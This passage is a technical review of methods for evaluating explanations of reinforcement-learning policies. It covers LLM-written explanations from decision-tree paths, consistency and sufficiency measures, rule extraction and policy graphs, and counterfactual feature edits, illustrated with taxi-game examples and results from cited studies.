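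Qwen3.5 got 85% right, Gemma 4 31B 70% and the small Gemma 3 1B 43%, while random answers got 51%. The test was weighted towards hard cases, and on randomly chosen ones the small model scored 55%, about the level of chance. The two larger models still got 15% and 30% of the test questions wrong, which makes them poor substitutes for the calculation.

Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails these questions can't be the basis for a faithful explanation of any policy. That seems too strong, because the questions concern the best possible behaviour, and a badly trained taxi drives into a wall for reasons unrelated to what the best move was. An explainer could know every optimal move and still be wrong about why the taxi hit the wall.

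The best way to check text about recorded features is probably to extract its claims with a language model and compare them with the state using a fixed rule.

### True of the state, wrong about the policy

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a description can fit the state and not the policy. Their main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. Each agent follows one of three behaviours:

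- Search: explore every room before dealing with rubble or victims.
- Rescue: deal with rubble and victims as soon as they turn up.
- Fixed: ignore both and move in a set pattern.

The researchers wrote these policies by hand, so they knew the true strategy behind every move, which nobody knows for a trained neural network.

Their explainer works in three steps:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the policy. The training method, called DAgger, also collects states that the tree itself reaches, so the tree learns what the policy would do after the tree's own mistakes.
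2. Run the state through the tree and list the conditions along its path. One path in the paper has 32 conditions, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and more than half of them only name a room where the engineer or the medic is not.
3. Give a language model the path, the action, the rules of the environment and some worked examples, and ask for a short explanation. The prompt warns that the agent may not be acting optimally.

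Every condition on the path is true of the state, because the tree selects the path by testing the state. The path's omissions are also informative. If it tests only which rooms are unexplored, the engineer is probably ignoring the rubble.

Two comparison methods used the same language models but did not give them the path. One gave them sampled pairs of states and actions from the agent's past behaviour, and the other gave them only the current state and action. The revealing cases are ambiguous states, in which a searcher and a rescuer would make the same move now but different moves next. For example, an engineer going east may be heading for an unexplored room or for rubble.

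A human expert scored GPT-4's explanations, 20 for each combination of method, behaviour and type of state (the paper doesn't give the number for the fixed behaviour). Each percentage is the share of explanations that identified the agent's strategy.

| Behaviour and state | Tree path | Sampled pairs | No behaviour information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
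| Search, goal one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Fixed pattern | 80% | 5% | 0% |

In ambiguous search states, GPT-4 identified the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases when given the path, and in none with the other two methods. Twenty cases is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain that gap. Without the path, GPT-4 defaulted to saying that agents on a rescue mission were trying to rescue people, which was right only when the agent really was a rescuer.

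The instructions for participants in a later study include the explanation that a medic goes west because there is a victim in the next room and every other room is explored and empty. But the medic then walks straight past the victim, so the reason is wrong. The explanation would still get a perfect truth score if all its facts were correct.

The path method has weaknesses that don't show in the strategy scores. In ambiguous search states, its explanations named the exact room the agent was heading for only 35% of the time. When a searcher's goal was one step away, they named it in 70% of cases, compared with 95% with sampled pairs and 90% with no behaviour information. This second result is an exception to the claim in the paper's text that the path method did better everywhere except in rescue states with a distant goal.

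The comparison wasn't entirely even, either. GPT-4 received the path as readable sentences, but it received the other methods' states as rows of ones and zeros, because full sentences would have taken up too much of the prompt. The format may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since GPT-4 did reasonably well on rescuers with the same rows.

A tree can also misrepresent the policy. In the rescue mission, the trees matched between 83% and 100% of the policies' actions. They matched 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent looks for a red ball. The system writes an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This prevents some errors, but the user gets no explanation when the two disagree. The tree and the policy can also choose the same action for different reasons.

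### How often do the explanations contain false statements?

The paper shows its rates of hallucination (false statements by the model) only in a chart. An earlier account of the same experiment, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), gives the numbers. Between 0% and 15% of the path explanations contained a hallucination, depending on the behaviour and type of state. With no behaviour information, the range was 12% to 60%. Sampled pairs did no better than no behaviour information, and they did worse for the fixed pattern, at 57% against 30%.

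*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, separated plain factual errors from unwarranted assumptions in 30 explanations per method. For the fixed pattern, explanations with no behaviour information contained fewer factual errors than those based on sampled pairs. The researchers found that the model made more cautious claims when it had less information, which led to fewer errors but made the explanations less useful.

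GPT-4o's rankings show a similar trade-off in Pacman. Among GPT-4's explanations, it ranked the one with no behaviour information most correct in 40% of cases and the path explanation in 32%, so judging by correctness alone would have favoured the more cautious explanation. But it ranked the path explanation most informative in 49% of cases, compared with 22% for the one with no behaviour information.

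For ambiguous search states, about 22% of the explanations generated without behaviour information contained a hallucination, and none identified the policy's strategy. A checker that looked only for false statements would have passed most of these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from the explanation GPT-4 had written. In ambiguous search states, its predictions were right 90% of the time with path explanations, 5% with sampled pairs and 30% with no behaviour information. When a rescuer's goal was one step away, path explanations did worst, at 40%, compared with 75% for sampled pairs and 65% for no behaviour information, because the path covers the current decision and contains little about what comes after. For the fixed pattern, sampled pairs gave the best predictions, at 65%, although the explanations named the strategy in only 5%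 of cases. GPT-4 had detected the agent's north-south movement but not the reason for it.

The researchers found no significant correlation between the number of false statements in an explanation and the accuracy of predictions made from it. This is plausible, since many false statements concern things that don't affect the next move. For example, the taxi's false destination would mislead a reader about the later journey, but not about the pickup. However, the experiment was small, so its result is only weak evidence that there is no correlation.

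### What 29 readers made of the explanations

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Each participant watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. In a separate task, they rated which of two explanations was more helpful. The study included path explanations, explanations based on sampled pairs, explanations by a human expert, and a template that only listed the conditions on the path.

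The researchers reported prediction accuracy as odds ratios. The odds are the number of correct predictions divided by the number of wrong ones, and the ratio compares the odds under two conditions. If people were right half the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 14 would mean they were right about 93% of the time with one. The intervals below follow from the standard errors in the paper's appendix.

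| Path explanation compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.15 | 6 to 33 |
| Explanation from sampled pairs | 18.14 | 5 to 61 |
| Template | 4.01 | 1.5 to 11 |

(The paper's main text attaches these ratios to different comparisons. The appendix labels each one, and the table follows it.)

The effects are large, but their size can't be estimated precisely from this study. Path explanations and the human expert's didn't differ significantly, but that comparison used only 16 pairs of answers, too few to show that the two are equally good. The template result is the most interesting one for a theory of fit. The template included every condition on the path and contained no hallucinations, yet people predicted worse with it than with GPT-4's prose, which was occasionally false. An accurate and complete explanation is of limited use to a reader who has to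 find the main point among dozens of conditions.

Participants' preferences followed a different pattern. They preferred path explanations to the template, but they preferred the human expert's explanations to the path explanations shown alongside them and, by implication, to the method as a whole. They showed no significant preference between path explanations and those from sampled pairs, although they were far worse at predicting the agent with the latter. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation from sampled pairs even though they knew it didn't match the agent's strategy, because it could have been right for some other policy.

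In the 2023 study with 40 people and 1,106 answers, Zhang and colleagues found that participants preferred path explanations to those from sampled pairs and did not prefer the human expert's. Neither finding was repeated in the later study, which is another reason not to rely on preference as a measure of fit.

The researchers asked readers to mark any false statements and found no significant link between the marks and the actual errors (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609). They conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. The data are too limited to settle this, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with anything from misleading marks to quite good detection. Still, it would be unwise to rely on readers as the safety check, and the researchers' advice to prevent false statements at the source is sound whether or not readers can detect them.

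The study's models are old. All the hand-scored results come from GPT-4, and the automatic rankings also include GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling. A current model might infer a search strategy from sampled behaviour, so the 0% does not establish a fixed limit of that method. The need for evidence about the policy is more likely to last, because in an ambiguous state, the state and action alone don't determine the strategy.

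Zhang and colleagues list further limits. Their trees need structured features and can't work directly from images. They don't expect the method to work where the language model lacks specialist knowledge, and they think it suits high-level actions better than streams of motor commands. Their participants were students, and they measured helpfulness with a single question. They also concede that an explanation isn't guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

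### Faithful to the scores or to the policy?

In a separate line of work, language models write narratives from feature-importance scores, and "faithful" has a narrower meaning. The scores usually come from SHAP, which gives each feature a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave language models a table of the four most important features and asked for about ten sentences. A second language model then extracted each feature's rank, direction of effect and value from each narrative, and fixed rules compared these with the table.

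agreement = number of extracted items that match the table ÷ number of extracted items

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) compute agreement separately for ranks, directions and values, leaving out values that the narrative doesn't mention. In their example about a student, which has four features, the narrative swaps the ranks of two features, reverses the effect of a third and gives one value as 5 instead of 4. Rank agreement is therefore 2/4 and direction agreement is 3/4.

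He and Martens feed such errors back to the writing model, which revises its text. In the best case, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. This is an impressive gain in reporting accuracy, but both papers assume that the SHAP table is faithful to the model. If the table is wrong, the revisions make the text match its errors more closely.

The narratives also include background assumptions that can't be confirmed from the table, such as that scoring goals helps a football team win an award. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score these by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". Ichmoukhamedov and Martens chose not to use the measure, noting that it had worked poorly for assumptions inside full narratives. Even a perfect version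 would measure how plausible an assumption is, and a policy's actual reasons may be implausible.

A text written from another explainer's output therefore needs two checks: whether it reports the output correctly, and whether the output is right about the policy. Zhang and colleagues' tree accuracy is only part of the second check, because it compares actions, not reasons. For example, if the log of the taxi that picks up in every corner contains no visit to an empty corner, a tree trained on it could use "the passenger is here" as its condition and match every recorded pickup. A sentence reporting that condition would agree with the tree and be true of each state, but it would give the wrong reason, since the taxi picks up because it is in a corner.

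## Do states described alike receive the same action?

Suppose a taxi attempts a pickup in every corner, and an explainer writes "The passenger is somewhere else" whenever the passenger is not on the taxi's square. In most of those states the taxi drives on, but in an empty corner it attempts a pickup, so the same sentence describes states that receive different actions.

A state's action consistency is the probability that a state drawn at random from those with the same description receives the same action. The explainer's score is the average action consistency over all states.

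Dasgupta and colleagues showed that this average equals the accuracy of a guesser who sees only the description and guesses each action as often as the policy takes it under that description. Always guessing the most common action for that description produces between half as many errors and the same number. Action consistency therefore measures how well a description predicts the action, which a description can do without giving the reason for it.

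### Eight taxi states by hand

The actions below are those of a taxi that has learned the game well.

| State | Taxi | Passenger | Destination | Action | Passenger here? | Taxi in a corner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | Y | Pick up | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | R | R | G | Pick up | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | G | G | B | Pick up | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | B | B | R | Pick up | Yes | No |
| 5 | R | Y | G | South | No | Yes |
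| 6 | Bottom-right corner | B | R | West | No | Yes |
| 7 | One square south of R | R | Y | North | No | No |
| 8 | One square south of R | Y | G | South | No | No |

Suppose one explainer writes only whether the passenger is here. The taxi picks up in all four "here" states, so each scores 1. In the other four it goes south twice, west once and north once, which gives scores of 2/4, 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The average over the eight states is 5.5/8, or 0.69.

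Another explainer writes only whether the taxi is in a corner. Among the five corner states, the three pickups score 3/5 each and the other two score 1/5 each. The three states outside corners all have different actions and score 1/3 each. The average is 3.2/8, or 0.40.

The score of 0.40 is only slightly higher than the 0.34 an explainer would get by printing the same sentence for every state. This baseline is higher for policies that choose the same action more often. If a policy takes one action in 95% of states, a constant sentence scores at least 0.90. Any report of a consistency score should therefore include the constant-sentence score.

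These sums treat the eight states as the whole world. In practice they would be a sample, and then there is a snag, because every state matches itself. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator removes the self-match:

estimate for s = other sampled states with the same text and the same action ÷ other sampled states with the same text

If no other state has the same text, the estimate for s is 0.

| Description | Score if these are all the states | Estimate if they are a sample |
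|---|---|---|
| Whether the passenger is here | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Whether the taxi is in a corner | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The same sentence every time | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| A full list of the state's features | 1.00 | 0.00 |

### True of more states than it explains

An explainer that is given the action can choose a sentence to match it. Suppose it writes "The taxi is in a corner" for states 1, 2 and 3 and uses other sentences for the rest. The action in all three states is a pickup, so their consistency is perfect, even though the sentence is also true of states 5 and 6, where the taxi drives off.

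Dasgupta and colleagues' second measure, sufficiency, detects this. It compares s with every state that fits the description, regardless of the text the explainer gave those states. Here the corner sentence is true of five states and the taxi picks up in three of them, so the sentence's sufficiency for a pickup is 0.6.

Their experiments include a similar case, in which they used rules called anchors to explain a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. An anchor might combine an upper limit on years of education with zero capital gains. One loose rule served as the explanation for 2,364 people, all with the same prediction, so its consistency was 1.0. But 7,438 people met the rule's conditions, and 389 of them had the opposite prediction, so its sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter rule had a sufficiency of 0.98 but served as the explanation for only 53 people.

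Measuring sufficiency requires a way to check whether an explanation written for one state is also true of another. *DISCRET* (2024), which explains estimates of how well treatments work, reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules. Where the check is possible, sufficiency is the better test of a stated reason. A reader who is told that the taxi picked up because it was in a corner will apply that reason to all corners, including those for which the explainer would have worded the explanation differently.

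### Texts that never repeat

A language model that writes freely will rarely produce the same sentence for two states. Each text then describes only one state, so its consistency is 1 by definition, because a state's action always matches itself. The full list of features in the taxi example gets its perfect score this way. The list would get the same score even if the policy chose an arbitrary action in each state.

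Dasgupta and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a simple classifier to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones and compared four ways of highlighting the words behind each prediction.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by the anchors method | 0.54 | 0.61 |
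| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word of the review | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting every word has a true score of 1.0 on both measures, but the estimate is 0 because no review occurs twice. Texts that occur only once also lower the estimates in other rows, because they score 0. With only two possible predictions, the predictions for repeated texts should agree at least half the time on average, so the 0.37 must partly reflect texts that occur only once.

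No estimator can reliably measure consistency from a finite sample in which no explanation repeats. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can produce identical, never-repeating explanations on every finite sample even though one has a true consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. Even when explanations do repeat, a large number of possible explanations requires a large sample. Dasgupta and colleagues tested decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true consistency was always 1.0. A tree with 2,048 possible explanations needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9.

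A consistency score means little without a measure of coverage. For free text, the useful measure is the share of sampled states that have the same description as at least one other sampled state. If that share is 5%, a perfect consistency score applies to only 5% of the sampled states.

One remedy is to treat two texts as the same when their embeddings are close. This is easy, but embeddings often miss a "not", so the method could group pickups with drives. The threshold must also be chosen carefully, because most texts end up in groups of their own if it is too strict, and all of them merge if it is too loose.

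Reducing each text to a short list of yes/no properties is safer for policies whose states are lists of features. The claim extractor used to check fit can supply the list. Measured consistency can depend on how coarse the list is, as Dasgupta and colleagues found with SHAP's numerical explanations. On the income data, the estimated consistency was 0.02 for the raw numbers, 0.11 after rounding to two decimal places and 0.95 after rounding to one. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left it at 0.0, while keeping only the signs of the numbers gave 0.33. No method was best on all six of their datasets.

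The third approach is to measure how uncertain the action remains once the description is known. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

share of uncertainty removed = (H(action) − H(action, given the description)) ÷ H(action)

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses this ratio to score highlighted words. In the eight taxi states, the action has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Knowing whether the passenger is here removes 57% of that entropy, and knowing whether the taxi is in a corner removes 17%. A sentence that is the same for every state removes none, which gives the ratio a baseline of zero.

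Counting still fails if every text is unique, but a trained model can make the predictions instead. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to predict the answer to a question from an explanation, then tested it on explanations it had not seen. Such a model can learn that "the rider is on this square" and "the passenger is here" go with the same answer. However, the score then depends on the model's reading ability as well as on the text.

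### Keeping the action out of the description

An explanation that names the action, such as "The taxi picks up because it likes the colour red", predicts the action perfectly, whatever reason it gives. Numerical explanations can have the same property. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical values must have identical outputs.

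*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such leaks inflate scores. It compared a set of relevant facts with a bare statement of the answer ("The answer is True") on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

| Measure | Relevant facts | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| RQ, an older accuracy-based measure | 0.138 | 0.406 |
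| REV | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. Chen and colleagues designed REV to give no credit to explanations that merely combine the question with the answer. It worked that way in their own tests, but here it still scored the bare answer higher than the facts.

Jiang and colleagues first train a small model to find the words that reveal the answer. They then rewrite those words to fit each possible answer and train the final evaluator on all the versions, so that it learns not to rely on those words. They argue that blanking out the words doesn't work well in free text.

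For a policy, the fix depends on how the sentence is generated. A template prints the condition and the action separately, so the investigator can score the condition alone. A language model may write "so it collects its rider" or otherwise hint at the action, in which case something like Jiang and colleagues' procedure is necessary. Nobody seems to have tried that procedure on explanations of policies.

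### Turning explanations into rules

Terra and colleagues start from the reader's assumption that when a stated condition holds, the stated action will follow. They turn the explanation into a program that acts on exactly that assumption, and score the program. The explanation itself comes from a log of the policy's behaviour:

1. Thresholds divide each feature into levels, from two ("low" and "high") up to seven.
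2. For each action, an algorithm called k-means sorts the states in which the policy took that action into clusters of similar states.
3. Within each cluster, the program keeps the most common combinations of levels until they account for 70% of the cluster, and drops the rest as outliers.
4. A feature enters the cluster's condition only if it has the same level in all the combinations kept.
5. A template joins the conditions for each action with "or".

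Terra and colleagues turn the text into rules by giving each condition a weight. For a new state, they add up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and choose the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, they use the nearest one. They tried four ways of setting the weights. The one that agreed best with the policy was the share of states meeting a condition where the policy took the given action, which is close to action consistency computed for a single condition.

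The rules are scored in five ways. Duplicated conditions are conditions listed under more than one action, such as "speed is low" as a reason both to accelerate and to coast. Uncovered states are logged states that match no condition. Length is the number of conditions. Agreement measures how closely the rules' actions match the policy's on the logged states. Reward is measured by running the rules in place of the policy.

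They tested four tasks:

- CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright.
- MountainCar, the hill-climbing task.
- LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task.
- A simulated mobile network with seven base stations and 10,000 users, in which each agent tilts an antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone. A step earns 0.6 for adequate signal strength and 0.4 for adequate signal quality.

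Accuracy can overstate how well rules agree with a policy. Suppose a policy accelerates in 90 of 100 states and coasts in the other 10. Rules that always accelerate are 90% accurate but contain nothing about coasting. F1 reduces this problem by combining precision and recall for each action. Precision is how often the policy takes the action when the rules choose it, and recall is how often the rules choose the action when the policy takes it.

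F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.95 for accelerating and 0 for coasting, so the plain average is 0.47. Terra and colleagues don't define their F1, but their recall figures often differ from accuracy, which fits an average that gives each action equal weight.

### More levels, fewer duplicates

Averaged over the four tasks, finer levels changed the scores as follows.

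| Levels per feature | Duplicated conditions | Length | Uncovered states | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 14.8 | 2.1% | 59.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 4.0% | 70.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 17.6 | 5.6% | 69.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 5.0% | 75.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 21.3 | 5.5% | 75.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 20.6 | 6.7% | 74.3 |

Some of the fall in duplicates follows automatically from adding levels. The antenna task has five features, so two levels per feature allow 32 combinations and seven allow 16,807, which makes two actions much less likely to share a combination. This is a mild form of the problem with texts that never repeat. The rise in F1 shows that the extra levels also captured something about the policy, at least up to five levels. Beyond that, the explanation gains little and leaves more states uncovered.

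The duplicate count also gives a condition that covers a handful of states the same weight as one that covers thousands. It doesn't detect overlapping conditions either. For example, "speed is low" and "speed is low and position is high" are different conditions, but both can hold in the same state and be paired with different actions.

Another experiment by Terra and colleagues shows that duplicates and coverage can mislead when reported without agreement. They varied the share of each cluster that the program keeps. Keeping everything gave the fewest duplicates (1.5, against 3.1 at 70%) and left no states uncovered, but F1 fell from 54.4 to 42.6. The likely reason is step 4, where a single odd state is enough to remove a feature from a condition, so the conditions become vague enough to cover every state.

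Terra and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds with one of two aims. To reduce duplicates, the program fits a small decision tree to the states that share a duplicated condition and tries the tree's dividing points as new thresholds. To raise F1, it nudges each threshold up and down and keeps whatever helps. These are the results for MountainCar with five levels:

| Thresholds | Duplicated conditions | Length | Uncovered states | F1 |
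|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.90 | 15.7 | 6.3% | 86.95 |
| Adjusted for fewer duplicates | 0.90 | 15.6 | 3.6% | 87.68 |
| Adjusted for higher F1 | 3.50 | 18.7 | 2.0% | 88.90 |

The rules still work with duplicates because their weights determine which action is chosen. But a person who finds the same condition under two actions has to compare percentages across two long answers. The thresholds with fewer duplicates therefore seem better for human readers, since they lower F1 by only 1.2 points. Even that difference may be partly noise, because the paper reports averages without their spread.

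Hayes and Shah's older method produced nothing for CartPole or MountainCar. On the other two tasks, with both methods using two levels, it covered every state and had a higher F1 than Terra and colleagues' method (35.1 against 28.9 in LunarLander and 60.2 against 52.4 for the antennas). However, its LunarLander explanation averaged 57 conditions, more than twice as many as the newer method's. Terra and colleagues' method does better on the antennas when it uses six levels, which the older method can't do.

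### Running the explanation in place of the policy

In MountainCar, the extracted rules got the car up the hill in some episodes. The antenna rules performed nearly as well as the original network, which had a reward of 0.554 per step. The reward was 0.544 for the two-level rules, and 0.505 with the F1 adjustment and 0.497 without it for the six-level rules. The two-level rules had the highest reward of the three rule sets even though they agreed least with the network (F1 of 59.3, against 70.7 and 69.5).

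The rules failed in CartPole and LunarLander. The CartPole rules matched the policy in about 73% of logged states, but their average reward was only 17% of the highest in that task. Terra and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong actions in a few critical states. Errors also accumulate over successive steps. If the rules had a 73% chance of matching the policy at each step, independently of the other steps, they would match it for ten steps in a row only about 4% of the time. One wrong push can then tip the pole into states that are rare in the log.

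An earlier experiment had more success with CartPole. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) built on Hayes and Shah's work. A policy graph has a node for each combination of yes/no properties and an arrow for each action, labelled with how often the agent takes it and where it leads. They built a second agent that looks up its state in the graph at every step and takes the original agent's most common action there.

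At first this agent dropped the pole in a large share of runs. Climent and colleagues traced the fault to the ten properties, such as "the pole is falling left". None of them could describe a pole that leans but holds steady because the cart is moving. They added two properties for that case and the agent worked. The explanations were already readable before the change, but reading them wouldn't have revealed that these properties were missing.

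They then compared several agents, built from 105 trained networks. Success means keeping the pole up for 200 steps.

| Who chooses the action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The trained network | 78.65% |
| The policy graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, at random each step | 72.95% |
| Network or random action, at random each step | 5.54% |
| Random action | 0% |

The mixed agents are a clever control because, if the graph's choices had conflicted with the network's strategy, alternating between the two should have hurt performance much more, as mixing in random actions did.

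A network and a graph with nearly equal success rates can still behave differently. Climent and colleagues compared how far the cart moved under each in the same scenarios and found a correlation of only 0.26. The graph also failed more often early in a run. When the network had 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the graph outperformed it. They conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the general strategy and may not explain every instance precisely. An explanation that performs better than its policy has left out some of the policy's mistakes, which are what matter for debugging.

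Compression is a likely reason the graph succeeded where Terra and colleagues' rules failed. The graph keeps an entry for every observed combination of properties, while the rules reduce the log to about 14 conditions. The agents and the length of the task also differed, so the comparison is rough.

A test that scores only the groups of states can miss faults in the words that describe them. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) cluster states by their features, values and actions before labelling each cluster with properties that most of its states share. They count it as an advantage that the choice of properties can't affect the graph's agreement with the policy. But this means that two clusters with different actions could get the same label without changing the agreement score. Their study with online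 workers did test the labelled graph. Of the 46 people with the graph, 87% named the car's likely next action after learning which node matched a picture of MountainCar, compared with 3% of the 33 people without a graph.

All these averages weight states by how often they occur, but the decisions that matter may be rare. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent is rewarded for going up on green and penalized for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks at random among left, down and right.

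A description that separates green from the other colours lets the reader predict exactly when the agent goes up, while one that separates red does not, because it groups green with yellow. Yet the red description leaves less uncertainty about the action, 0.95 bits against 1.15 for the green one (the paper gives 0.71 and 0.89, respectively). The red description also wrongly scores higher on action consistency, 0.61 to 0.54. This happens because the agent acts at random on red. No description could predict those choices, so the maximum score for a policy that acts at random is below 1, and an investigator should estimate that maximum before attributing a low score to the explainer.

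The same thing happened in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup together. In one kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, so they have to pass ingredients across it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues described one cook's states in several ways and built a copy of the cook from each description. The original pair averaged 108 points.

| Description | Uncertainty about the action | Copy's points compared with the original |
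|---|---|---|
| Own situation only | 1.70 bits | −108 |
| Plus what the partner is holding | 1.57 bits | −108 |
| Plus where the partner is standing | 1.65 bits | +1 |
| Plus both | 1.49 bits | +9 |

Adding what the partner holds to the state description made the cook's actions more predictable than adding where the partner stands, but the copy of the cook built from that description never delivered a soup. Anyone who compared the two descriptions only by counting matching actions would have chosen the wrong one.

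## Does changing a stated feature change the decision?

The taxi in the earlier example attempts a pickup in every corner. If its log shows a passenger in every corner it visited, the explanations "The passenger is here" and "The taxi is in a corner" predict those pickups equally well. An investigator can find out which is right by moving the passenger elsewhere and running the policy again. The taxi still attempts a pickup in the corner, so the passenger's presence wasn't the reason.

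The test has four steps:

1. Pick a feature that the explanation gives as a reason.
2. Change its value and leave every other feature as it was.
3. Run the policy on the edited state.
4. Compare the new action with the original one, then repeat with other values.

For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, relevance is simply the share of edits that change the action. If the policy chooses at random, the investigator has to compare probabilities:

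relevance(f, s) = average, over the edits, of ½ × the sum over all actions a of |π(a given s′) − π(a given s)|

Suppose a taxi goes south with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.4, and an edit changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The edit moves 0.5 of the probability from south to west, so it counts as 0.5. When the policy is deterministic, every edit counts as 0 or 1, and the formula gives the share of edits that change the decision.

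Some black boxes return only an action, without the probability of each action. If such a policy is random, the investigator has to run it many times on both the original and edited states. Comparing single runs would be misleading, because a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability will give different actions in half of all pairs of runs, even when the state is unchanged.

Here are the scores for the fully trained taxi, standing on R with a passenger bound for Y.

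| Feature | Possible edits | Edits that change the pickup | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's location | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Taxi's position | 24 | 24 | 1.00 |
| Destination | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The results for the passenger and the destination follow from the robustness region Elashkin and Grumberg computed. Their search covers only two of the 24 edits to the taxi's position, so the position row relies on the assumption that the network never attempts a pickup away from the passenger.

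### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Relevance measures whether a reason is necessary, meaning that the action depends on the feature having its present value. A reason can also be sufficient, meaning that the action stays the same as long as the reason holds, however the other features change.

sufficiency(F, s) = share of states that keep the features in F and vary the rest in which the policy's action is still π(s)

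Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency measure has the same aim, but they estimate it from inputs that occur in the data, while an investigator with a state editor can construct the cases.

The passenger's location is necessary for the pickup but far from sufficient. If the passenger is on R and the taxi could be on any of the 25 squares, a competent taxi picks up the passenger only when it is also on R. The passenger's location and the taxi's position are sufficient together, because the taxi then makes the pickup for every destination possible for a passenger on R.

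Testing only necessity can approve a wrong reason. Suppose an explainer writes that this taxi picked up because it was in a corner. Moving the taxi to any of the 21 squares outside the corners changes the action, so the corner gets a perfect score. But every such move also leaves the passenger behind. Two other edits expose the mistake:

- Leave the taxi in the corner and move the passenger. The taxi drives off, so the corner isn't sufficient.
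- Move the taxi and the passenger together to B, which isn't a corner. The taxi still picks up, so the corner isn't necessary.

A good test therefore needs a rival explanation in mind, and an edit for which the two make different predictions.

### Edits to states that never occur

The destination's score of 0.33 looks wrong, because a pickup is legal whatever the destination. The score comes from a single edit, probably the one that changes the destination to R, where the passenger already is.

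The taxi never has to act in that state. Under Gymnasium's rules, no episode starts with the passenger at the destination. The taxi and passenger can be at the destination together only after a successful drop-off, which ends the episode. The network's choice there never affected its reward, so that choice is an arbitrary by-product of training. If the investigator leaves this edit out, the destination's relevance falls from 0.33 to 0.

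Of the problem's 500 states, 100 have the passenger at the destination. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include these states to probe the policy's logic beyond ordinary play. That makes sense for an engineer worried about faulty sensors, but an explanation of an ordinary pickup should use only edits that lead to states where the policy may have to act.

The size of an edit also matters. Suppose a robot stops whenever an obstacle is less than five metres away, and an obstacle is two metres away. Moving it to three metres does not change the decision, although distance is the only reason the robot stopped. Edits to a numerical feature should cover the values it takes in practice, and the test report should list the edits.

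Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the choice of edit can change a score. They tested two methods of highlighting the words behind each prediction, using seven language models that classified texts. They kept the top-ranked 20% of the words and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They then compared how much of the model's original confidence remained with the result for 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlighted words beat.

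For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same words looked clearly important in one test and worse than random in the other. On long film reviews, replacement had the higher win rate, at 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. The largest gaps are unusual, though. In five of 28 comparisons for one highlighting method, the choice of edit moved the win rate across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence.

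These experiments score highlighted words rather than written sentences, but anyone who edits a state faces a similar choice, such as whether to set an agent's supply of wood to zero or to a typical amount from the log. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two kinds of edit and treating a disagreement between them as real uncertainty, which is good advice for policies too.

### When two causes hide each other

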